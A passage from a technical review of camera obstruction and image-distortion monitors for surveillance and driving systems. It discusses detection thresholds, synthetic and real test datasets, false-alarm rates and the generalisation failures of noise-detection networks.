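- the texture is below 45% of the reference,
- the mean brightness has shifted by more than 20 and at most 45 levels, and
- the mean brightness lies between 60 and 120.

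A further check on a coarse grid rejects frames whose pattern of change suggests lighting. If the reference brightness is 100 and the reference texture is 10, a grey cover that changes them to 70 and 3 triggers a warning. A darker cover that changes them to 40 and 1 hides more but triggers no warning, because the brightness shift of 60 is too large. The rule for abrupt changes also misses this cover, because it requires a shift of more than 80. When Ma and colleagues reviewed 69 surveillance clips without an alarm, they found two missed events, both close-range covers whose brightness shift fell outside the limits.

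Frames that cause a warning are never added to the reference. In a test with a lasting cover, a version that updated the reference with every frame soon treated the cover as normal and stopped warning, while the version that used only clean frames kept warning. But this protection starts only after a warning, and dirt that builds up over hours doesn't trigger one. It changes the texture very little within 12 frames, about half a second at 25 frames a second, so each frame passes as clean and the dirt gradually becomes part of the reference.

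The main test used 320 short synthetic sequences, half of them with a cover or an abrupt change. The monitor caught 93.8% of the covers and 48.8% of the abrupt changes, with a false alarm rate of 6.9% and an F1 score of 0.800. A simple comparison of brightness histograms caught every cover and abrupt change, but it raised false alarms on 57.5% of the normal sequences and had an F1 score of 0.777. The covers shifted brightness by 24 to 40 levels, well inside the monitor's limits, so the 93.8% detection rate is for covers that fit the monitor's rule. When Ma and colleagues varied the shift from 5 to 80 levels, the detection rate dropped outside those limits.

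In a further synthetic test, the median delay was zero frames and the longest was 10. The monitor raised no false alarms on 9.09 hours of public recordings without tampering, but that result is still statistically compatible with a rate of up to 0.33 false alarms an hour, or almost eight a day. Most of the recordings lasted only a minute or two, so few can have included a whole sunset.

Results on other data were much weaker. The UHCTD dataset is surveillance video with simulated covers, defocus and camera movement. On its 4.5 million frames, recall was 2% to 3% and the false alarm rate was 4% to 5%, so the monitor was more likely to warn on a normal frame than on a bad one. Only 22 of the 576 events met the monitor's own criteria, and it caught 9 of those. On still photographs from two outdoor cameras, it flagged 20% to 39% of the images taken through a physically obstructed lens and at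 most 0.9% of the normal ones.

Ma and colleagues say the monitor is not meant to detect small partial covers, defocus that leaves the brightness unchanged, or a camera that somebody has turned or moved. The small covers it excludes include the 3% patch that hides the pedestrian. They also say that objects close to the lens need testing on site. The monitor would be hard to use in a car, where entering a tunnel can change brightness and texture as much as covering the lens does.

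### Water, low sun and darkness

Fog, mist or humidity can leave a thin film on the lens that lowers contrast without hiding anything completely. A film over the whole lens has no edge to outline, and in a single frame it looks like fog in the air, except that it lowers contrast as much on the road just ahead as at the horizon. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) imitates such films by blurring driving images inside WoodScape's stain shapes, but it leaves out the stray light that a real film would add.

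Raindrops are harder to detect because each one acts as a small lens. A drop on the glass bends light from a wide angle into a small area and often shows an upside-down image of the scene. It can therefore contain sharp edges and bright sky, and its contents change as the car moves, so a detector cannot rely on a loss of texture or a lack of variation to find it. The first method in *Let's Get Dirty*, which pastes dirt onto an image, is not expected to work for drops because their appearance depends on the scene around them. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) instead simulates the path of light through each drop, which supplies an exact mask, and trains one network to find and remove the drops. The harm from drops also varies by task. In one WoodScape image, an object detector still finds a bus behind a large drop, but the segmentation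 of the road around it breaks down.

Systems differ on whether glare from a low sun counts as soiling. Das and colleagues list sun glare and clouds among the things their network mistakes for opaque dirt, whereas ClearSightNet deliberately counts pixels saturated by the sun as occluded. Excluding glare makes sense for deciding when to wash the lens, since washing does not remove it, but a saturated area still contains no information for the perception model. Glare moves across the image when the car turns and dirt does not, so this movement can be used to distinguish them. Low sun can also reveal dust that was invisible at noon, in which case both glare and dirt are present.

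At night, mud may be no darker than the road behind it, and large parts of the image hardly vary even through a clean lens. Passing headlights help because they brighten the clear pixels and leave those behind opaque mud dark. The surveillance monitor's rule for detecting a covered lens can't trigger when the mean brightness is below 60. Noise can also hide a cover. In a dim scene with a texture of 4, the texture would have to fall below 1.8 for the lens to count as covered, but independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 produces an average difference of about 2.3 between neighbouring pixels even when the lens is covered. The monitor can also mistake a clear lens for a covered one when the camera starts up in the dark, because it treats any frame with a mean brightness below 15 as covered until it has collected its first clean reference.

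## Testing monitors on synthetic and real distortions

A monitor's results depend heavily on the test images. For example, Ma and colleagues' surveillance monitor detected most instances of a covered camera in their own synthetic sequences but very few of the bad frames in a dataset from another source. An ideal test would use real distortions of known severity and include a clean image of each scene for comparison. Synthetic test sets include clean images and known severities, but their distortions are simulated. Test sets with real distortions usually lack both the known severities and the clean images, since nobody can photograph a street at the same moment with and without fog.

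### Synthetic test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known synthetic test set. Their software applies 15 distortions to photographs from the ImageNet collection:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
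- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each distortion has five levels of severity, which makes 75 distorted versions of every photograph. Where possible, the software also varies the distortion within a level. For example, each image gets its own fog pattern.

ImageNet-C gives a monitor's developer the type of distortion, its level and the exact original. The type label is slightly incomplete because the dataset stores all its images as lightly compressed JPEG files. An image labelled as Gaussian noise therefore also has slight compression damage, and if a monitor correctly reported both, one would be counted as a false alarm. The dataset also has no obstructions, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. Its frost distortion, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, is the closest it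 has to a dirty lens.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the set to test image classifiers. For each distortion type, they add up a classifier's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network. ResNet-50 averages 76.7% on this measure, so it makes about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Testing a monitor requires different measures, such as its recall for each distortion type and level and its false alarm rate on the original images.

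*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same 15 distortions to three sets of images with labelled objects, including Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries. The object detector Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean accuracy on the set with the simplest images, but only 33% on Cityscapes, which has many small objects.

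The same experiments show why level 3 of one distortion is not comparable with level 3 of another. Distortions that changed the pixel values more tended to leave accuracy slightly higher (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness alter the whole image but preserve local structure, whereas impulse noise does a lot of damage by altering only a few pixels.

Foggy Cityscapes, which Michaelis and colleagues also used, has a more meaningful severity scale because a physical quantity, the attenuation coefficient β, defines each of its three densities of synthetic fog. The share of light that reaches the camera from an object at distance *d* is exp(−β*d*). At β = 0.005 per metre, 78% of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches the camera, and at β = 0.02, 37% does. Faster R-CNN's average precision fell from 36.4% without fog to 30.2%, 25.1% and 18.7% as the density rose. Engineers can measure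 β on a real road, so they could at least check a monitor's fog estimate against an instrument.

DRIVE-C, the set of ten driving clips that Aher filmed in Michigan, extends synthetic testing to video. Each distorted clip is aligned pixel for pixel with its clean original over 128 frames, or 4.3 seconds. The five distortion levels correspond to 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clean originals are ordinary camera footage, and the night clips, typically shot at 1/40 second and ISO 1600, already contain noise.

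In a real camera, defocus happens in the lens, before the sensor adds its noise, so the image is blurred but the grain stays sharp. Software that blurs a finished night image smooths the grain as well. A monitor trained on such images could learn to associate defocus with unusually low noise, which would be wrong for a real lens.

### Real bad weather

The Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021, *ACDC*) is one of the most carefully labelled sets of real distortions. It has 4,006 images recorded on Swiss roads, about 1,000 each of fog, rain, snow and night. Annotators labelled the pixels of every image by class, such as road, car or person, which took an average of 3.3 hours per image.

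Each image has a counterpart, matched by GPS position, from a daytime drive along the same route in clear weather. The two views are only approximately aligned and the traffic differs, so subtracting one image from the other would show displaced buildings and different cars as well as the weather. The counterpart can be used to measure false alarms on clean images, but not to measure the damage pixel by pixel.

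ACDC has no severity labels, and Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of each recording where the condition was intense, so the dataset can't be used to test how a monitor responds to light fog. Annotators first labelled what they could recognise in the bad-weather image alone, then used the clear-weather counterpart and the original video to correct and complete the labels. A mask marks the pixels whose label changed between these two stages, where annotators could not identify the content from the bad-weather image alone. This mask is useful for testing a monitor that maps unreliable regions.

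In ACDC, the camera was in front of the windscreen for the night and clear-weather drives but behind it for fog, rain and snow. A network trained on ACDC could therefore score well at separating clear weather from rain by detecting reflections or a tint from the glass, without learning anything about rain. Testing on ACDC after training on other data reduces this risk, but if a monitor reacts to windscreens, its score would still be inflated.

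*DAWN* (Kenk and Hassaballah, 2020) is a more varied set, but it has no severity labels or clean versions of the same scenes. Kenk and Hassaballah searched Google and Bing for traffic pictures with terms such as "foggy" and "sandstorm", then selected 1,000 by hand. They sorted the pictures into fog, rain, snow and sand and drew 7,845 boxes around vehicles and people. The pictures come from several countries and presumably from many cameras, so they are a good test of whether a monitor works beyond its training data.

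DAWN also has no category for clear weather, so it can't provide a false alarm rate by itself. *In Rain or Shine* (2022), a study of object detectors, supplemented DAWN with good-weather images from COCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of everyday photographs. A monitor tested on this combination could reach a high AUROC by distinguishing traffic scenes from pictures of kitchens and pets.

Even a correct weather label may not mean that the image is distorted. BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, records the weather for each video, but Michaelis and colleagues found that its "rainy" images often show only a wet road. Faster R-CNN scored 27.6% on the rainy images and 27.8% on clear-weather ones. If testers counted all the rainy images as distorted, a monitor that correctly gave no warning on a sharp picture of a wet road would lose recall.

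| Test set | Distortions | Severity label | Clean comparison image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 15 synthetic types | Five levels | Exact original |
| Cityscapes with the same distortions | 15 synthetic types | Five levels | Exact original |
| Foggy Cityscapes | Synthetic fog | Three physical densities | Exact original |
| DRIVE-C | 12 synthetic types, on video | Five levels | Exact original |
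| ACDC | Real fog, rain, snow and night | None | Same place on another drive |
| DAWN | Real fog, rain, snow and sand | None | None |

Aher writes that filling the gap would take a controlled recording campaign that continuously measures visibility, dirt on the lens, lighting and perception accuracy at the same time.

### Do synthetic scores predict real ones?

Real test images are expensive, so it would help to know whether synthetic ones give the same results. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this for segmentation models in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took models trained on clean Cityscapes images and scored each one on Cityscapes images with the 15 synthetic distortions and on real images from ACDC. They applied the synthetic distortions only at severity level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level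 5 too strong. The score was the average overlap between predicted and true areas.

Each model is then one point on a graph of real score against synthetic score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line, so the synthetic score would predict the real one perfectly. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes, from U-Net (2015) to the much larger InternImage models (2023). The ranges in the last column below are rough estimates that assume each correlation comes from 26 independent models.

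| Synthetic distortion | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Each model's worst score over the 15 distortions correlated slightly more strongly with ACDC than its average score did. Other accuracy measures gave similar results. There is no figure for rain, because the 15 distortions do not include it.

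Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic distortions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and that researchers need not collect real images for this purpose. A larger benchmark, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), repeats the claim. The average of 0.759 and the figure for snow support it fairly well, but the figures for fog and night do not, since both are compatible with no relationship. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows, because many of the models belong to the same few families. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic fog and brightness fail to capture the real conditions.

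The weak results may stem from how ImageNet-C simulates these conditions. It draws fog as a random cloud pattern over a flat picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Its brightness distortion lightens the picture, while driving at night produces darker images with noise and headlight glare. Synthetic frost predicted the results in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so matching synthetic distortions to real ones by name is unreliable.

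Some of the 0.759 correlation may also reflect overall model quality. A better model tends to score higher on any set of street images, clean or not, and Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores rather than each model's drop from its clean score. But quality can't explain all of it, because then the correlations for fog and night would also be high.

These correlations describe how perception models rank, whereas a monitor has to recognise the distortion itself. Suppose three segmentation models score 70, 60 and 50 in synthetic snow and 60, 50 and 40 in real snow. The correlation is 1, but a monitor trained on the synthetic snow may have learned to recognise only the streaks that the software draws, and so give no warning in a real snowstorm. Conversely, synthetic fog may rank the models badly, yet a monitor trained on it could still learn that low contrast means fog, which may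 be enough to recognise real fog.

Only a test on real distortions can show whether a monitor trained on synthetic ones also works on real ones. Aher's monitor recognised the weather in DAWN with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%, which is more relevant evidence for monitors than any of the correlations in the table.

### What a sound test requires

Test images should come from different scenes and cameras than the training images. Otherwise nearly identical frames can end up in both sets, as in WoodScape's official split. Sakaridis and colleagues split ACDC by geography, so the training, validation and test areas do not overlap, even across different conditions. They also selected images that were at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart within each recording.

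DRIVE-C is also split by scene, with five scenes for development and five for testing. But all three night scenes are in the test half, while the motorway and the car park are in the development half. If a monitor did worse in the test half, the cause could be the unfamiliar scenes or the darkness. ACDC and DRIVE-C each used a single camera model, so testing on a new camera requires a second dataset.

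The test should also include a type of distortion absent from training. Morales and Habibi tested their network on an unseen scene, but with distortions from the same software as in training. Their overall accuracy of 54.4%, which combines camera and radar, therefore does not measure performance on unfamiliar distortions.

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) ruled that classifiers must not train on any of the 75 test distortions. Researchers who need distortions for training or tuning can use a separate set, with one extra type in each of the four categories. Michaelis and colleagues kept the same division for object detection, with speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation as the four extra types.

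Testing a monitor requires a wider separation between training and test distortions. Gaussian blur and defocus look much alike, so detecting one after training on the other is weak evidence that a monitor can detect unfamiliar distortions. Leaving a whole category out of training, such as all four kinds of blur, is a harder and more informative test.

A monitor that targets one type of distortion should still be tested on many, as an experiment in the 2018 paper shows. Hendrycks and Dietterich used Donoho and Johnstone's wavelet estimate to measure the noise in each image, then removed noise in proportion. On ImageNet-C, this raised ResNet-50's average error measure from 76.7% to 82.1%. They attribute this to the filter slightly blurring images that had no noise, which cancelled out the gain on noisy ones. A test on noisy images alone would have missed the harm to the other images.

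Mixtures of distortions are harder to cover. Fifteen distortions form 105 possible pairs, and with five levels of each there are 2,625 combinations, not counting the order in which the software applies them. DRIVE-C has only one distortion per clip, although its public scripts can combine them. Aher's training software for the KITTI monitor combines distortions in pairs, but it never pairs extreme glare with severe low light, which a camera records when a car with bright headlights approaches on an unlit road.

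Sakaridis and colleagues deliberately kept combined conditions out of ACDC, so each recording has only one condition. The ACG benchmark, which *BTSeg* (2023) uses to test segmentation, is better suited to testing monitors on combinations. It has 922 real images selected from four other datasets, and some of these images combine conditions, such as rain at night.

Clean but difficult scenes, such as tunnels, unlit roads, plain skies and low winter light, matter just as much because they cause many of the false alarms. ACDC's clean images are easy because they all show clear weather by day. DRIVE-C has three clean night clips, which are harder, and its baseline network was wrong on two of them. However, DRIVE-C has no tunnels, roadworks or night scenes outside the city.

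Ten clean clips are also too few to measure a false alarm rate. Each clip shifts the measured rate by 10 percentage points, and a monitor that raised no false alarms on all ten could still have a true rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 1%, a monitor would need to process about 300 independent clean scenes without a false alarm. The 76,800 distorted frames in DRIVE-C do not help, because they all come from the same ten scenes.

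Finally, the developers should set the warning threshold before they see the test images. Otherwise they can pick a value that happens to suit those images. Aher followed this rule by using none of the DAWN images for training or setting thresholds.

DRIVE-C shows that a fixed threshold can reveal errors that correlation misses. For fog, the network's average health score was 0.057 at the lowest severity, 0.041 at the middle one and 0.028 at the highest. The scores fall in the right order and correlate moderately with the target (0.50). But by Aher's formula the faintest fog should score about 0.90, so any reasonable threshold would treat barely visible fog as an emergency.

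A developer could combine most of these steps using existing data. They would train the monitor on synthetic distortions of KITTI images, excluding all blur, and set its threshold using the clear-weather counterparts of ACDC's 406 validation images. Testing on the 2,000 ACDC test images and their counterparts would then give a recall for each of the four conditions and one false alarm rate. If the true false alarm rate were 1%, the 2,000 counterparts would produce about 20 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about half a percentage point. Tests on the excluded blur, mixtures and difficult clean scenes would need additional images.

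### False alarms when distortions are rare

Even a well-designed test can misrepresent how a monitor would perform in daily use, because test sets contain a far higher proportion of distorted images than a normal drive. In DRIVE-C, 600 of the 610 clips are distorted, so a monitor that warned on every clip would be right 98% of the time.

On the road, almost every frame is acceptable. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 1,080 false alarms an hour.

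Most warnings would also be wrong. Suppose one frame in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million frames, or about nine hours of driving, it would catch 950 of the 1,000 bad frames but also warn on 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 warnings, or about 9%, would be correct. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

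A driver would experience the 1,080 false-alarm frames as fewer separate alarms, because errors tend to persist rather than scatter at random. Whatever causes an error in one frame is usually still there in the next. The same 1% amounts to 36 alarms an hour if each lasts one second, or 30 frames, and to one alarm every hour and 40 minutes if each lasts a minute.

How long errors persist also determines whether it helps to wait for several warnings before acting. A system could require five warnings in a row, which takes a sixth of a second. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false warning, five in a row would have a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and false alarms would practically disappear. But if a dark tunnel confuses the monitor for three seconds, all 90 frames trigger a warning, and the rule suppresses only the first few. The benefit of such a rule therefore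 has to be measured on continuous video, not calculated from the single-frame error rate.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define a suitable measure, flip probability, for ImageNet-P, a companion set of short sequences in which a distortion changes slightly from frame to frame. Flip probability is the share of consecutive frame pairs in which a classifier's answer changes. Applied to a monitor, it would measure how often the warning switches on or off, and half of those switches start new alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1% and alarms that last 30 frames on average, the flip probability on acceptable frames is 2 × 0.01/30, or about 0.07%.

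Counting events instead of frames can also greatly change the share of correct warnings. Suppose the 1,000 bad frames in the example all come from one splash of mud that stays on the lens for 33 seconds, while the 9,990 false alarm frames form 333 alarms of one second each. The driver then gets one correct warning and 333 false ones. With the same recall and false alarm rate per frame, the driver would get 950 correct warnings and five false ones if the bad frames were isolated glitches and the false alarms all came from five long tunnels.

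AUROC reflects none of this, because it does not depend on how rare bad frames are or on the order of frames in the video. The table shows what different AUROC values could mean for a monitor with its threshold set for 95% recall, when one frame in 1,000 is bad. It assumes that the scores of bad and acceptable frames follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | False alarm rate | False alarm frames per hour | Share of warnings that are correct |
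|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 25% | 26,800 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 5,400 | 2% |
| 0.9975 | 1% | 1,080 | 9% |
| 0.9999 | 0.015% | 16 | 86% |

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 is unusable here because about 98% of its warnings are wrong, while one with an AUROC of 0.9999 is fairly good. Real scores rarely follow perfect bell curves, and the result depends on the most extreme acceptable frames, which a small test set may not contain.

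False alarms per hour of ordinary driving would be a more useful figure, but measuring it takes a lot of footage. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm in 100 hours, developers would need about 300 hours of clean driving with no false alarms. The clean clips in DRIVE-C last 43 seconds in total. A monitor that raised no alarms in that time could still raise about 250 an hour.

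## What noise-detection networks miss

A noise-detection network learns to detect a fixed list of distortions, which software usually adds to photographs from a few cameras, and it typically checks one frame at a time. It may miss anything outside those limits. Researchers have measured some of these failures, though mostly in related networks: classifiers, which name the object in a picture; denoisers, which remove noise; and quality networks, which predict how people would rate a photograph. The other failures are inferences from how noise-detection networks work.

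### Distortions absent from training

Training on one kind of noise may not help at all with another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks to sort pictures into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Networks trained on a single distortion outperformed people on images with that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which adds a random value to every pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people. Even when training covered eight distortions but left out one of these two kinds of noise, accuracy on the missing kind was only 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it.

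Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got a much more encouraging result in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a ResNet-50 classifier trained on clean photographs and continued its training with Gaussian noise on half of the images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Some improvement was to be expected because ImageNet-C includes Gaussian noise, but accuracy on the 12 non-noise distortions also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Training with speckle noise, which grows with pixel brightness, gave 46.4% on the full set. Accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the training noise, and the best standard deviation was about 0.5 for pixel values from 0 to 1.

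Rusak and colleagues suggest that the earlier study failed to find this benefit because it used far stronger noise. It also trained its networks from scratch. The two results are compatible in any case, since a network can gain an average of five points over 12 distortions and still fail almost completely on one of them.

Both studies tested classifiers, which should give the same answer with and without noise, whereas a monitor's output should change when noise appears. If unfamiliar noise moves a classifier's features far from those of clean images, a monitor that measures this distance may detect the noise easily. Training like that of Rusak and colleagues could make such a monitor worse by making the features less sensitive to noise. Neither study tested such a monitor, so their figures don't measure how often one would miss an unfamiliar distortion.

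*Content-Distortion High-Order Interaction for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2025) compares its image-quality network, CoDI-IQA, with ten other methods on TID2013, a set of 25 photographs with 24 types of synthetic distortion. Each method was trained on 23 types and then graded images with the remaining one. The score is the rank correlation with human ratings, which is 1 if the method puts the images in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The comparison includes ARNIQA, a network that groups images by their distortion and inspired the training method of Becker and colleagues.

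| Distortion left out of training | BRISQUE | ARNIQA | CoDI-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Impulse noise | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| JPEG compression | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Contrast change | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Local blocks of wrong colour | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Shift in overall brightness | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Average of all 24 types | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

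The newer networks graded unfamiliar noise and blur well but did much worse on local blocks and changes in brightness or contrast. *Blind Image Quality Assessment Using A Deep Bilinear Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) had already found that quality networks fail on local blocks and brightness shifts. Its own network, DB-CNN, did well on unseen distortions that looked like ones from its training, which may explain the good results on noise and blur. TID2013 contains several kinds of noise, so leaving out one still leaves similar kinds in the training set. A test that left out all noise or all blur would probably give lower scores.

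As with the fog scores in DRIVE-C, ranking images correctly does not guarantee correct warnings. If a network scores four increasingly noisy images at 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, where 1 is the best score, the rank correlation is perfect, but a monitor that warns below 0.8 would miss all four.

*Image Quality Assessment* (2026) repeats the test on the same 24 distortion types and finds that the network handles unfamiliar distortions considerably better when it can also use a clean reference image. A fixed surveillance camera can store such an image, but a moving car has no clean copy of the street ahead.

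Large general-purpose networks do not necessarily recognise distortions either. *Uniformity First* (2025) tested CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, on the 15 distortions of ImageNet-C. CLIP chose among captions that read "a photo corrupted by" followed by the name of a distortion. It did reasonably well on defocus, motion blur and fog, but poorly on most of the others. CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models may do better.

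The most practical remedy is to train on as many distortions as possible and add a monitor that doesn't need a list of known distortions, such as one that measures distance from clean images. Deliberately crafted changes to an image can still escape such a monitor. *LIQA* (2021) proposes lifelong learning, in which a quality network keeps learning new distortions after its initial training. This helps only after somebody has noticed the new distortion and collected examples.

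### Real noise and real photographs

In *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017), Tobias Plötz and Stefan Roth showed how poorly results on synthetic noise carried over to real cameras. Their Darmstadt Noise Dataset contains 50 scenes from four cameras. They photographed each scene twice, once at high gain for a noisy image and once at low gain with a longer exposure for a nearly clean one. They then used software to correct small camera shifts and lighting changes, so that the remaining difference between the two images was almost entirely noise.

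In the Darmstadt experiments, BM3D, a 2006 method that uses no neural network, was the best denoiser overall, although newer methods had beaten it on synthetic noise. On raw images it reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 46.6 decibels, compared with 42.7 and 45.0 for two learned methods. On finished colour pictures, the output of one learned method was no closer to the clean images than the noisy originals were (29.9 and 30.0 decibels respectively). Both learned methods had been trained on Gaussian noise, whereas the noise in finished pictures is correlated between neighbouring pixels and colour channels. The real noise was also much weaker than expected, with a standard deviation averaging about 2.7 levels out of 255 in the raw images, while researchers usually tested with at least 10. A noise-detection network trained only on such strong noise might classify images with ordinary camera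 noise as clean, though the experiments did not test this.

Those denoisers are now old, but the gap has persisted. In *Noise2Noise Revisited* (2026), the choice between synthetic and real training pairs made a difference of about 8 decibels, or a sixfold difference in mean squared error. On heavy synthetic noise, however, the networks trained on real pairs scored 5.4 to 6.8 decibels lower than those trained on synthetic pairs, and one network trained on real pairs made some images worse. As a quick check for a factory camera whose noise may drift, the paper suggests counting the output pixels that are completely black or completely white. An unusual share suggests that the noise no longer resembles the training data.

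Better synthetic noise can close much of the gap. *Diffusion-Based sRGB Real Noise Generation via Prompt-Driven Noise Representation Learning* (2026) uses a generative network to imitate the noise in finished camera pictures. Denoisers trained only on its output matched or beat those trained on real noise on two sets of smartphone pictures, and did better on two sets from larger cameras. An equal mix of real and generated noise gave the best results on all four sets. The same approach could supply training images for noise-detection networks, but the experiments covered only denoising.

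Quality networks have a similar problem with ordinary photographs. According to the CoDI-IQA paper, networks trained on synthetic distortions typically struggle with real ones, and vice versa. CoDI-IQA did better than two older networks in every test that trained on synthetic images and evaluated on real photographs, or the reverse, without any adjustment to the new data. One reason for the difficulty, given in *Regression-free Blind Image Quality Assessment with Content-Distortion Consistency* (2023), is that real photographs often contain unknown and complex distortions that the distortion component of that paper's method does not model well.

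Scores drop even between one synthetic set and another. DB-CNN reached a rank correlation of 0.97 when trained and tested on the LIVE set, but only 0.48 when trained on LIVE and tested on the larger KADID-10K set. CoDI-IQA fell from 0.98 to 0.72. LIVE has 5 types of distortion and KADID-10K has 25, so unfamiliar types account for part of the drop.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Syn-to-Real IQA*, trace the problem to how researchers build synthetic datasets. KADID-10K has 10,125 distorted images, but they come from only 81 photographs, each with 25 distortions at five levels. Li and colleagues examined the features of a network trained on these images and found that high-quality images clustered by original photograph and low-quality ones by type of distortion. Medium-quality images tended to join one of these clusters instead of forming a smooth transition. The network had partly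 learned to recognise the particular photographs and distortions in its training set.

Li and colleagues also derive a limit on the gap between a network's training error and its error on new images. The main terms that do not depend on the network shrink as the number of independent scenes, *m*, grows. One is proportional to 1/√*m*, so halving it takes four times as many scenes. More distorted copies of the same scenes do not reduce this term. The CoDI-IQA experiments are consistent with this. Increasing the training share from 10% to 70% of the images raised the correlation from 0.917 to only 0.926 on KADID-10K, but from 0.762 to 0.861 on CLIVE, a set of real photographs.

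Their remedy, SynDR-IQA, adds new photographs that differ from the existing ones, distorts them in the same way, and estimates their ratings from those of similar photographs. It also removes some images from clusters of near-duplicates. Li and colleagues report better results on both real photographs and other synthetic sets. By the same reasoning, a driving monitor is better trained on thousands of different streets than on thousands of distorted copies of a few. The images in Morales and Habibi's training set came from only two scenes.

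### Several distortions at once

Two distortions can hide each other's effects. Suppose the pixels on a surface normally vary with a standard deviation of 10. Fog that lets through 30% of the light reduces this to 3. If the camera also raises its gain at dusk and adds noise with a standard deviation of 9.5, the total becomes √(3² + 9.5²), or about 10. A monitor that measured only local variation would detect neither distortion, although most of the variation is now noise. A trained network can use more information, but it may still misjudge the combination if it was not trained on images with both fog and noise.

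There are few measurements so far of how well these networks handle images with more than one distortion. *GraphIQA* (2021) examined how a quality network represents images that combine blur with compression or blur with noise, neither of which was in its training. It concludes that the network can "somehow" handle them, but that conclusion is not a measure of recall. Becker and colleagues train their monitor on random chains of distortions, which is a sensible remedy, but their "mixed-corruption" test applies only one distortion to each image and varies the type across the test set. A good result there would not show that the monitor can handle an image that is both foggy and noisy.

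Training should apply combined distortions in the order they occur in a camera, with fog first, then noise, then compression. The network also needs a separate output for each distortion.

### A new camera or new software

A monitor can also fail on a camera it was not trained on, even if its training covered the same distortions. Plötz and Roth found that noise depends mainly on the camera and its gain setting, and that exposure time has little effect once these are fixed. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) lists differences between units of the same model, such as a slightly misaligned lens or different lens material, among the factors that affect an automotive camera. A software update to the ISP could change the image as much as a new sensor would.

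Suppose a monitor gives clean images an average distortion score of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the scores follow a bell curve. A threshold of 0.316 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. If a new image signal processor sharpens the picture and raises every score by 0.07, the false alarm rate rises to about 18%. If it smooths the picture and lowers every score by 0.07, false alarms almost disappear, but recall for mildly distorted images that used to score 0.35 on average falls from 75% to 23%.

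Networks that score image quality can be less accurate on photographs from a different collection than the one they trained on. On CLIVE, DB-CNN had a rank correlation of 0.85 when it trained on other CLIVE images, but 0.76 when it trained on KonIQ-10K, another photograph collection. With the same change, the better version of CoDI-IQA dropped only from 0.90 to 0.88. The scenes and the people who rated them changed along with the cameras, so the cameras' share of the drop is unknown. For driving monitors, the effect of changing only the camera or ISP is still an inference.

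Engineers usually reset the threshold using clean images from the new camera. This restores the false alarm rate but doesn't test whether the monitor still detects distortion. To test that, they should also add known distortions to raw images from the new camera, run them through the new ISP and measure recall. Adding the distortions to finished images would bypass the ISP, which is the part of the system that changed.

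### Small faults lost in an average

Many image networks divide the picture into a coarse grid, calculate features for each cell and then average them over the whole image. This can almost erase a local fault. Take an image of 640 by 384 pixels and a grid whose cells are 32 pixels wide and high, which makes 20 × 12 = 240 cells. Suppose one feature measures obstruction, with a value of 0.10 in every clean cell and 0.90 in a blocked one. If dirt blocks a single cell, the average becomes

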